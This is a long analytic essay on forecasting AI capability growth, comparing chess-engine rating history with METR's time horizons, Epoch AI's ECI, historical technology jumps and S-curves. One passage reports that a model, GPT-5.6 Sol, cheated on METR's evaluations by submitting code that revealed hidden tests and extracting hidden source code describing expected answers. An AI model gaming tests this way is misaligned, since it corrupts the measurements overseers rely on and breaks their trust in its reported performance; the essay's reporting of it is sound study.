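Chess engines became superhuman only at chess. General language models have been improving at almost everything, so their chess play is a useful test of whether broad progress also makes a model strong at a particular task.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves before each turn. Those without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and most of their losses came from failing to follow instructions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, won 45%. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium setting. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting earned a rating of 758, only slightly above the average chess.com user's.

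Language models have since improved at chess. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, began ranking them at the game in August 2025. Its opening tournament banned outside engines and gave the models no list of legal moves, according to *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* (Jacobs). By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) described their performance as a significant improvement over Gemini 2.5. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first among 265 models on another leaderboard, with a rating of 1,869.

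The difference between 758 and 1,869 would have taken engines more than 20 years at their historical pace, but it is not a reliable measure of a year's progress because the ratings come from different opponents and rules, and the leaderboard's scale may not match chess.com's. A 2023 estimate put the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1,750, roughly a thousand points above o3. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the wording and format of the conversation.

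*chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) rates current models much lower, describing their play as novice-level. On its measure of how well a model keeps track of the board, GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. A person who knows the rules would score about 1. The evidence is weak because the document uses its measurements to support a thesis chosen in advance. Still, several models that write excellent software apparently lose track of where the pieces are, which people who know the rules rarely do.

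Language models can play chess very well after special training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a rating of about 2,630 for a Llama-type model trained on chess. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton introduced Queen, a small language model connected to a network from the chess engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports ratings of 2,697 for Queen and 2,987 for the engine network alone. Without that network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Almost all of Queen's strength comes from the engine, and the language model mostly adds the ability to explain the moves.

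### What carries over to AI

The relationship between computing power and ratings is probably the most useful part of the chess record, because forecasters can use it to adjust the rate of progress. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, while the computing power used to train leading AI models grew four- to fivefold a year, more than four times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If AI gained 242 points on some task for each tenfold increase in computing power, as chess programs did, it would gain about 160 points a year and go from a 10% to a 90% expected score in five years. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year and took 20 years. The comparison is loose because chess programs used their computing power during games, while AI companies use much of theirs for training. Still, it shows that applying the 20-year figure directly to AI would be a mistake, even if AI gained exactly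 as much from added computing power as chess programs did.

The return itself is less likely to carry over to other tasks, because it came from searching a game tree with fixed rules. A lawyer preparing a case, for example, has no complete list of possible moves to search.

Every chess game also ends in a clear win, loss or draw, so engine developers can test changes over thousands of games overnight and keep only those that help. In fields where success is harder to judge, developers can't easily tell which changes to keep, so progress would probably be slower or less even.

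The goal in chess stayed fixed, and the best human players barely improved. The highest human rating rose from 2,851 in 1999 to 2,882 in 2014, about two points a year, while engines gained around 50 points a year. People who use AI at work may improve faster than chess players did, which would mean AI takes longer to overtake them.

Claude Shannon, who wrote one of the first papers on computer chess, hoped in 1950 that solving it would help with problems "of greater significance". Chess engines turned out to be too specialised for that. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could not play Go, and beating Lee Sedol took different methods and another 19 years. The date when a program beat a top player at chess was a poor guide to when one would do so at Go, although the two games resemble each other far more than either resembles office work.

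A reader of Christiano's post objected to using chess at all, because researchers choose it for its long and consistent record, and a task can have such a record only if programs improved at it slowly and evenly. When programs go from useless to excellent at a task within two years, nobody collects 50 years of ratings for it. The histories that are easiest to study will therefore make AI progress look slower and smoother than it has been.

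## Whether AI has a yardstick like a chess rating

Forecasters of computer chess could rate programs and human champions on one scale, where a gap of 100 points always means the same expected score. Engine efficiency is an even better-defined measure, because it has a physical meaning and an upper limit.

Nobody has found a unit for AI comparable to a chess rating. Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which give very different impressions of how fast AI is progressing.

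### One trend on two scales

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | A leading model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February) |

The last column has two different models because METR had published no horizon for Astra by early October 2026. Epoch AI's September page on Astra gives its score as 167, 17 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. Epoch AI says the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The time horizon more than tripled in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so on an ordinary graph it rises much more steeply than the ECI.

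Yet both measures show much the same progress, and METR's horizon would look much like the ECI on a logarithmic graph. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth. GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit this rule fairly well. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher on the ECI and has a horizon 61 times as long, which is about four points per doubling.

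The same progress in chess can look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow 100,000-fold. A reader of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, commented that the ECI's straight line likewise already describes exponential improvement. People who call progress steady or explosive therefore need to name the scale.

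The choice of scale matters much more when a forecaster extends the line. Suppose the only data are the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. A straight line through the hours adds 8.4 hours every six months and reaches the target in 2035. A straight line through their logarithms multiplies the horizon by 3.4 every six months and reaches the target in spring 2027.

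Past data can help forecasters choose between the two. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted the horizons, measured in hours, much better than a straight line did. The ECI's straight-line trend is also an empirical finding, because the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses no information about dates or computing power. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend on whichever scale has produced a straight line so far, without claiming that the scale measures capability in any deeper sense.

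### Whether capability has a natural scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), the essay that reader was discussing, argues that neither measure can support claims about how much more capable AI has become. Such claims need an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere, as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees and at 50. A person who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than a person who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. Test scores that track ability only loosely can still rank people or models, but they must track it much more closely to measure how far apart those people or models are.

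The ECI tries to recover distances with a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (capability − difficulty))).

Here α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, successive one-unit gains in capability raise a model's score from 27% to 50%, then to 73%, then to 88%. If α is 2, a single unit raises it from 50% to 88%.

Although the ECI and Elo formulas look alike, an ECI point lacks the fixed meaning of an Elo point because Elo has no equivalent of α, which varies by benchmark. In theory, a gain of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8 against every opponent. A gain of one ECI point multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by a factor that depends on the benchmark.

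Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together. That works only if all the benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape, and Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should. Without this assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. He concedes that replacing Epoch's logistic curve with another shape across all the benchmarks would make little difference. He cites a test in the *Rosetta Stone* paper in which a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did.

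Lewis is more worried that the measuring scale changes along with the models. Benchmark designers write new tests to separate the models of their own time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the formula counts some of that extra steepness as improvement in the models, it will overstate how fast they progressed. He thinks this may explain part of the acceleration that both measures show in 2024, but calls his evidence far from conclusive.

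The time horizon may not avoid these problems, even though it is measured in hours, a real unit. Lewis shows that its logarithm closely follows a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon matching about six percentage points. He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because of how the time people need rises with difficulty. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies that time, a model that improves by equal steps would complete tasks that take people exponentially longer. Task length also depends on who does the task. On some maintenance work for METR's own code, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as the contractors whose times METR normally uses.

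Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719 minutes, with its predecessor Opus 4.5, which has one of 293. He argues that if every extra minute were an equal gain in capability, the new version would have added more than all earlier AI research put together. He rightly regards that as absurd, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that more than doubles in one step. A chip with 2.5 times as many transistors as the last one adds more transistors than the last one had, and engineers don't find that odd because they don't equate transistors with capability. Lewis's argument is a good reason not to treat hours as units of ability, but forecasters can still predict how long the horizon will be in hours.

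His criticism rules out applying chess's rate of progress to AI, because nobody can say whether 14 ECI points a year is faster than 50 Elo points a year. It is a much weaker objection to forecasting when a model will overtake a person, since that forecast doesn't depend on how the scale is stretched. The forecast still needs a person's score on the scale and a trend that continues.

Lewis considers money the least bad summary of AI progress, since what people pay for a better model at least reflects its worth to them. Another reader of his essay replied that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, so it is a poor measure of how fast capabilities improve.

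### How reliable METR's figures are

METR's task collection was running out of difficult tasks by early 2026. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Any fixed collection has this problem. At Lewis's rate of six points per doubling, going from no tasks completed to all of them would take about 17 doublings, and a model that already completes 80% has room for only about three more.

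The time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and just over one hour at 80%, a 14-fold gap. Kwa and colleagues had found four- to sixfold gaps in earlier models. A company that needs reliable work would therefore find the model much less capable than the headline figure suggests. METR does not report a horizon at 99% because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

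Even the 50% figure is easy to misread, because a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours 17 minutes on METR's original task collection. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always succeeded at could rely on it for those.

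METR's method of fitting a curve can also lower a model's score when the model passes more tasks. In an example from Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes cuts its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner. Winning more games never lowers a chess player's rating. METR also fixed a statistical mistake in March 2026, which reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

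Cheating caused a larger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

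| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of how cheating is scored. At sevenfold growth a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may penalise a model that could have completed the task honestly, while discarding attempts that involve cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Chess engines don't pose this problem, because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who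 has won.

These problems have left gaps in the record. In early September, the newest entry in METR's log was from May, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. To assess progress at Anthropic, METR instead used the company's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, METR estimated a higher trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

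### Tests that run out

Epoch AI can usually use a single benchmark for one to three years before the best models score too close to the top to be compared. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A far stronger model could add only five points to the first score and two to the second, so a graph of either would flatten even if progress did not slow.

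FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 98%. If the benchmark were a chess opponent, that would be a gain of nearly 1,200 Elo points. Chess engines took more than 20 years to improve that much.

But that comparison assumes that a model's benchmark score rises with ability no faster than a chess player's score against a fixed opponent. If most of the benchmark's problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement could let a model solve nearly all of them at once. In June 2026 Epoch AI also replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise could therefore come from repairs to questions that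 no model could have answered correctly before.

The ECI avoids the ceiling by linking benchmarks. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder the new one is and place models that took only one of the two on the same scale. Like Elo, the index has no maximum score. It still needs designers to keep producing harder tests, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

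Linking also means the scores are never final. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift without anyone testing it again. The shifts tend to be small. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another, well within its 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. That margin hardly affects a trend over several years, but it matters when comparing successive models, which often differ by only a few points.

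Epoch AI also warns that developers may publish only their best results or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem of selective reporting but not that of training for benchmarks.

### One general ability or many

A single score makes sense only if there is something general to measure. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, Steve Newman questioned whether anyone could yet see everything that general ability involves. He argued that people discover how large some problems are only by solving parts of them. Driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but their developers kept meeting situations they had not foreseen. People disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.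 Nobody could have discovered these problems while the cars still had trouble staying in their lanes.

Newman thinks general intelligence is the same kind of problem. Programs came to play chess by searching through moves, although people had assumed that a machine would have to think to play. More recently, in Newman's view, GPT-4 showed that shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge were enough for a high score on a school biology exam, which people had assumed required substantial reasoning. Each success showed that the test covered less of human ability than people had believed.

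In chess the target stayed fixed. If Newman is right, AI's target moves away as models approach it, and forecasts that treat it as fixed will predict human-level AI too early. Suppose models gain 14 ECI points a year, but each year researchers raise their estimate of human-level ability by seven points. The gap would then close at half the expected speed, and if the estimate rose by 14 points a year, the gap would never close.

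Part of his argument looks weaker now. He noted that the tasks language models could do in the GPT-4 period were ones a qualified person could finish in a few minutes, without revision or background knowledge of a particular workplace. He expected that simply making such models larger would not take them much further. By 2026, however, models were completing some tasks lasting several hours. METR's typical example of a task that long is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault.

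His point about background knowledge still holds. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and compares models with people who are new to the work. In its studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Defenders of a single score can reply that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from the same category and pairs from different categories, and reports median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79. Individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Some agreement is inevitable because the index is built from those benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the same kind of data and found that one dimension accounts for most of the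 differences between models. It also found a smaller second pattern, which it called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they can arise from models improving at everything over time, even if the models have many separate abilities. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are strongly correlated between ages three and fifteen because both grow with age, but the correlation mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI acknowledges the same effect in its data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

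If AI keeps improving at coding, mathematics and science together, one index will describe the trend, whatever the reason, and that may be enough for a forecaster. But the index can't show that AI is also improving at work without a benchmark, and a shared trend doesn't mean AI is equally good at every skill. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two fields both grew sevenfold a year and one was 100 times longer, the other would be about 2.4 years behind.

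### What a forecast of human equivalence needs

Russell and Norvig could compare chess programs with Kasparov's rating, but Epoch AI's index has no human score to compare models with, and adding one would be hard. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

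The time horizon uses people only to set the task lengths. Lewis mentions that METR's contractors themselves have a horizon of about 1.5 hours. GPT-5 had passed them by that standard in 2025, although nobody takes this to mean that it could replace a software engineer. Forecasters therefore choose a longer target, such as METR's one month, and if they choose the wrong one, the forecast date will be wrong even if the trend continues perfectly.

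A chess-style forecast would need people and models to do the same work under the same conditions, with an agreed way to decide who did it better. The tasks would have to be hard enough to distinguish between models even after they far surpass the best people, and some would have to stay unchanged for years to reveal a trend. They would also have to include the messy, context-dependent work that current tests mostly leave out. Researchers could meet these conditions much more easily for a single occupation than for intelligence in general.

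Even direct contests would not give every kind of work a scale as good as Elo. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always prefer her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Ratings based on the first employer's choices would put Alice far ahead, while the second's would put the two nearly level. If Bob were a steadily improving AI system, both employers would see him catch up with Alice on the same date, but the first would see him go from clearly worse to clearly better much faster.

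## Whether steady trends last

A trend forecast can fail because a single advance jumps far ahead of the trend, progress levels off at a ceiling, or the rate of progress changes.

### Jumps, counted in years

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, researchers looked for jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the length of bridges to the energy of particle accelerators. For each new record they calculated

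jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years since the last value.

A sudden jump can interrupt a steady trend, as happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. That year, a new material raised it by nearly 60 kelvin, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

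Some trends were so sparse or erratic that a surprising new record meant little, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years but considered only 20 of them clear breaks. Ten events produced clear breaks of more than a century.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
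| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
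| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | temperature | 140 |

Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one such jump. This overstates the share for technologies in general because the researchers were looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about 90 suggestions by asking people online, offering a reward and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They call the result a loose upper bound. The rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade.

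The number of jumps also depends on which curve the researchers expected a trend to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against straight lines and exponentials, but none when measured against a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. With that steeper curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrank from 400 years to between 11 and 13.

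### New physics and hidden thresholds

Explosive power jumped with nuclear weapons because they used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Chemical explosives rearrange atoms, while nuclear weapons split their nuclei, which hold far more energy. Engineers couldn't approach that power gradually, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. AI Impacts found no clear progress on cost, but its evidence was weak. The project that built the first bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

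The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, caused a jump in crossing speed but needed no new physics. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. With enough range, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by also tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by tracking ships alone.

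Nobody has identified an equivalent of nuclear fission for AI, although physicists in 1930 could not have identified fission either. A hidden threshold seems a more likely cause of a sudden jump. Suppose an office job has ten necessary parts, and AI improves steadily at all of them but lags on one. The number of such jobs that AI can do alone will stay at zero until it masters that last part, and may then rise very quickly. Forecasters can partly guard against this by measuring each part separately.

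Measuring a jump by how many years of usual progress it covers makes jumps look rarer in fast-moving fields. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about 390,000 in one step, taking it from 16 hours to roughly 3,000 years of full-time work. A one-year jump would multiply it by only 3.6, yet many people would consider that abrupt. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess ratings or photo classification, but that is weak evidence that AI can't surprise people.

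### Sempere's random list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated a base rate for big jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, rather than by searching for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 12 of them (24%) had probably made a big jump, including aviation, radar and transistors. He guessed that about a third of the 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. For technologies that do jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year, because the average wait was 88 years from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. AI Impacts' figure for such trends was 0.2% a year.

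Sempere then raised his estimate of the chance that AI will see a large, clear jump at some point to 30%. If AI is the kind of technology that jumps, he put the chance of a jump at 2% a year. Together, these figures give about a 5% chance over the next ten years. He said he based the adjustment on forecasting experience, not on a principled method.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere thought a big jump was plausible, and had confirmed jumps in three. That is close to his guess of a third. But some of Sempere's technologies, such as robotics, are broad fields with many separate trends. A broad field is likely to have a jump somewhere even if any one trend rarely jumps, so 24% may be reasonable for AI as a whole but far too high for a single measure such as the ECI.

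Another critic pointed out that a jump at some point in AI's history is much more likely than a jump just as AI reaches human level. If the chance of a jump during a century is 24%, and the jump is equally likely to come in any decade, the chance for a given decade is about 2.4%. The critic also expected heavy investment to make jumps less likely, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

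### Why airliners stopped getting faster

According to IEEE Spectrum, the speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 km/h on the large ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 of 1958, an average of 5.6% a year. Airliners have hardly become faster since. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1958 would have predicted speeds of about 28,000 km/h by 2020, roughly that of a satellite in low orbit.

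Cost ended the trend toward faster passenger flight, even though higher speeds were physically possible. AI Impacts reports that the airspeed record rose by about 26 km/h a year until 1956 and then by about 208 km/h a year until 1976, so records sped up just as passenger speeds were about to level off. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,000 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners, and many countries banned it from flying at full speed over land. Physics was a large part of the cost, because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound.

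AI could level off in the same way, with developers still building record-setting models that few customers would pay for. A forecaster who tracked only the best model's score would miss that the models most people used had stopped improving.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

On the simplest S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling L grows at the rate

growth rate = g × (1 − x/L),

where g is the rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than at the start. At 50%, it is half as fast.

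Because of METR's margin of error, a slowdown would be detectable only once the horizon was fairly close to its ceiling. For models since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Growth would have to slow by about 19% before the doubling time passed 161 days. On this curve, that happens when the horizon reaches 19% of its ceiling, with fewer than two and a half doublings left. The ceiling could therefore be only 100 hours when a model reaches a 16-hour horizon, and METR's data would still be compatible with no ceiling.

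In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate when AI progress would slow. They fitted a sum of several S-curves to the number of well-known AI systems built since 1950, and checked the result against the number of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would decline around 2035 to 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough.

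Their forecast has two serious weaknesses. It counts systems and papers, and those counts can level off while the systems keep improving. The data also end in 2023, before the supposed midpoint, so the estimate of the ceiling comes from less than half of the curve. Jin and colleagues point out that an S-curve fits the number of papers on language models better than an exponential does. But an S-curve can never fit worse, because an exponential is an S-curve with a very distant ceiling.

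Their model does help explain why some trends last much longer than the designs behind them. Suppose every design levels off, but every five years engineers introduce a new one with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. The best available design then improves by an average of about 58% a year for as long as the replacements keep coming. Chess engines improved like this, with new programs replacing old ones that gained little from faster computers. Transatlantic travel also sped up this way, as liners gave way to propeller aircraft, which crossed the ocean non-stop at 196 km/h in 1919, and then to jets. The trend ended when most airlines did not buy supersonic aircraft, the next design.

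A forecaster who sees one method reaching its limits still has to ask whether another is ready to replace it. Jin and colleagues assume there will be no new breakthrough when they forecast a decline, so their forecast can't show whether a replacement is ready.

### AI's slope has already changed

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after Jin and colleagues' data ended. Epoch AI reports that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models.

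In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, but in October 2024 rather than April. The ECI's estimated change came five months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is slightly wrong or something else had already sped up progress.

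Evidence besides the timing also links the acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch AI compared how well several curves fit four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. For those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Part of the acceleration may still come from changes in the tests, as Lewis suspects.

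A change in slope takes time to detect. If a trend speeds up from 8 points a year to 15, it is less than two points above the old line after three months, which is about the margin of error on a single model's score. After a year it is seven points above, which is easy to see.

Jumps and changes of pace often occur together. In AI Impacts' study, 15 of the 38 trends sharply changed pace at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The new pace lasted much longer in some trends than in others. The intensity of the brightest artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year, then grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. The faster pace in airspeed records lasted only 20 years.

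There may have been another change at Anthropic in late 2025, when its models began to improve about 1.9 times as fast by METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

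### From 16 hours to a month

The choice of slope matters even for short forecasts. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 months | March 2028 |
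| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months | March 2027 |

Later data have barely changed the two slower rates. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to April 2026, METR's doubling times are about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

The fastest rate depends partly on which tasks METR used. On its older collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would put the month-long horizon about a year away instead of ten months. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest.

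A longer record reduces the error in the slope, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula, but only if the underlying rate has stayed the same, which it probably hasn't here. The rates since 2023 and 2024 seem better guides than the full series for a target less than four doublings away, because the ECI's faster pace had continued into September 2026. Two years of faster growth is too little evidence for a ten-year forecast.

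### What could bend the trend next

Spending on data centres can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. If it already equals 2% of US GDP each year, as Jones estimated, five more doublings would bring it to 64%. Investors will stop well before that unless AI makes the economy much larger.

If spending on training levels off, the effect on capability depends on how much of the progress comes from computing power. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while spending rises, but only 41% a year after spending levels off, because chips still get cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, the slower growth is less than a quarter of the old pace. If capability depended only on computing power, the long-run doubling time of METR's time horizon would lengthen from 196.5 days to about 860, and going from 16 to 167 hours would take eight years. If better algorithms supplied half of the progress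 and kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would be about 320 days, and the same increase would take about three years. Progress in algorithms might slow too, though, because researchers need chips to test them.

Shortages of electricity and memory chips could limit AI progress even while investors are willing to pay. If a company's computing power grew 4.5-fold a year and its chips did 40% more work per unit of energy each year, its electricity use would grow from one gigawatt to about 33 gigawatts in three years, as much as 33 large nuclear reactors produce. AI chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Such shortages would delay new data centres and raise prices before they stopped progress. METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic, but that finding covers only one company and the next 12 months.

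The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers may run out of room to expand the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for this can expand it 50-fold without buying chips, by moving capacity from other training. Once it takes up half, the company can at most double it this way, and further growth requires new chips. If the faster progress since 2024 came mainly from this expansion, the speedup should fade. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026, but Ord's forecast only covers 2027 onward.

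Companies can also slow down deliberately. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

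A short pause in AI progress would be very hard to detect in METR's data. At a doubling time of 88.6 days, a two-week pause would leave the time horizon about 10% shorter than it would have been. METR's uncertainty is much larger than that, since its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. A six-month pause would leave the horizon at about a quarter of its expected length, or about half at the long-run rate. If progress then resumed at the old pace, the trend would continue as before, but six months later. A pause at one company would have even less effect if a rival with a nearly equal model kept going.

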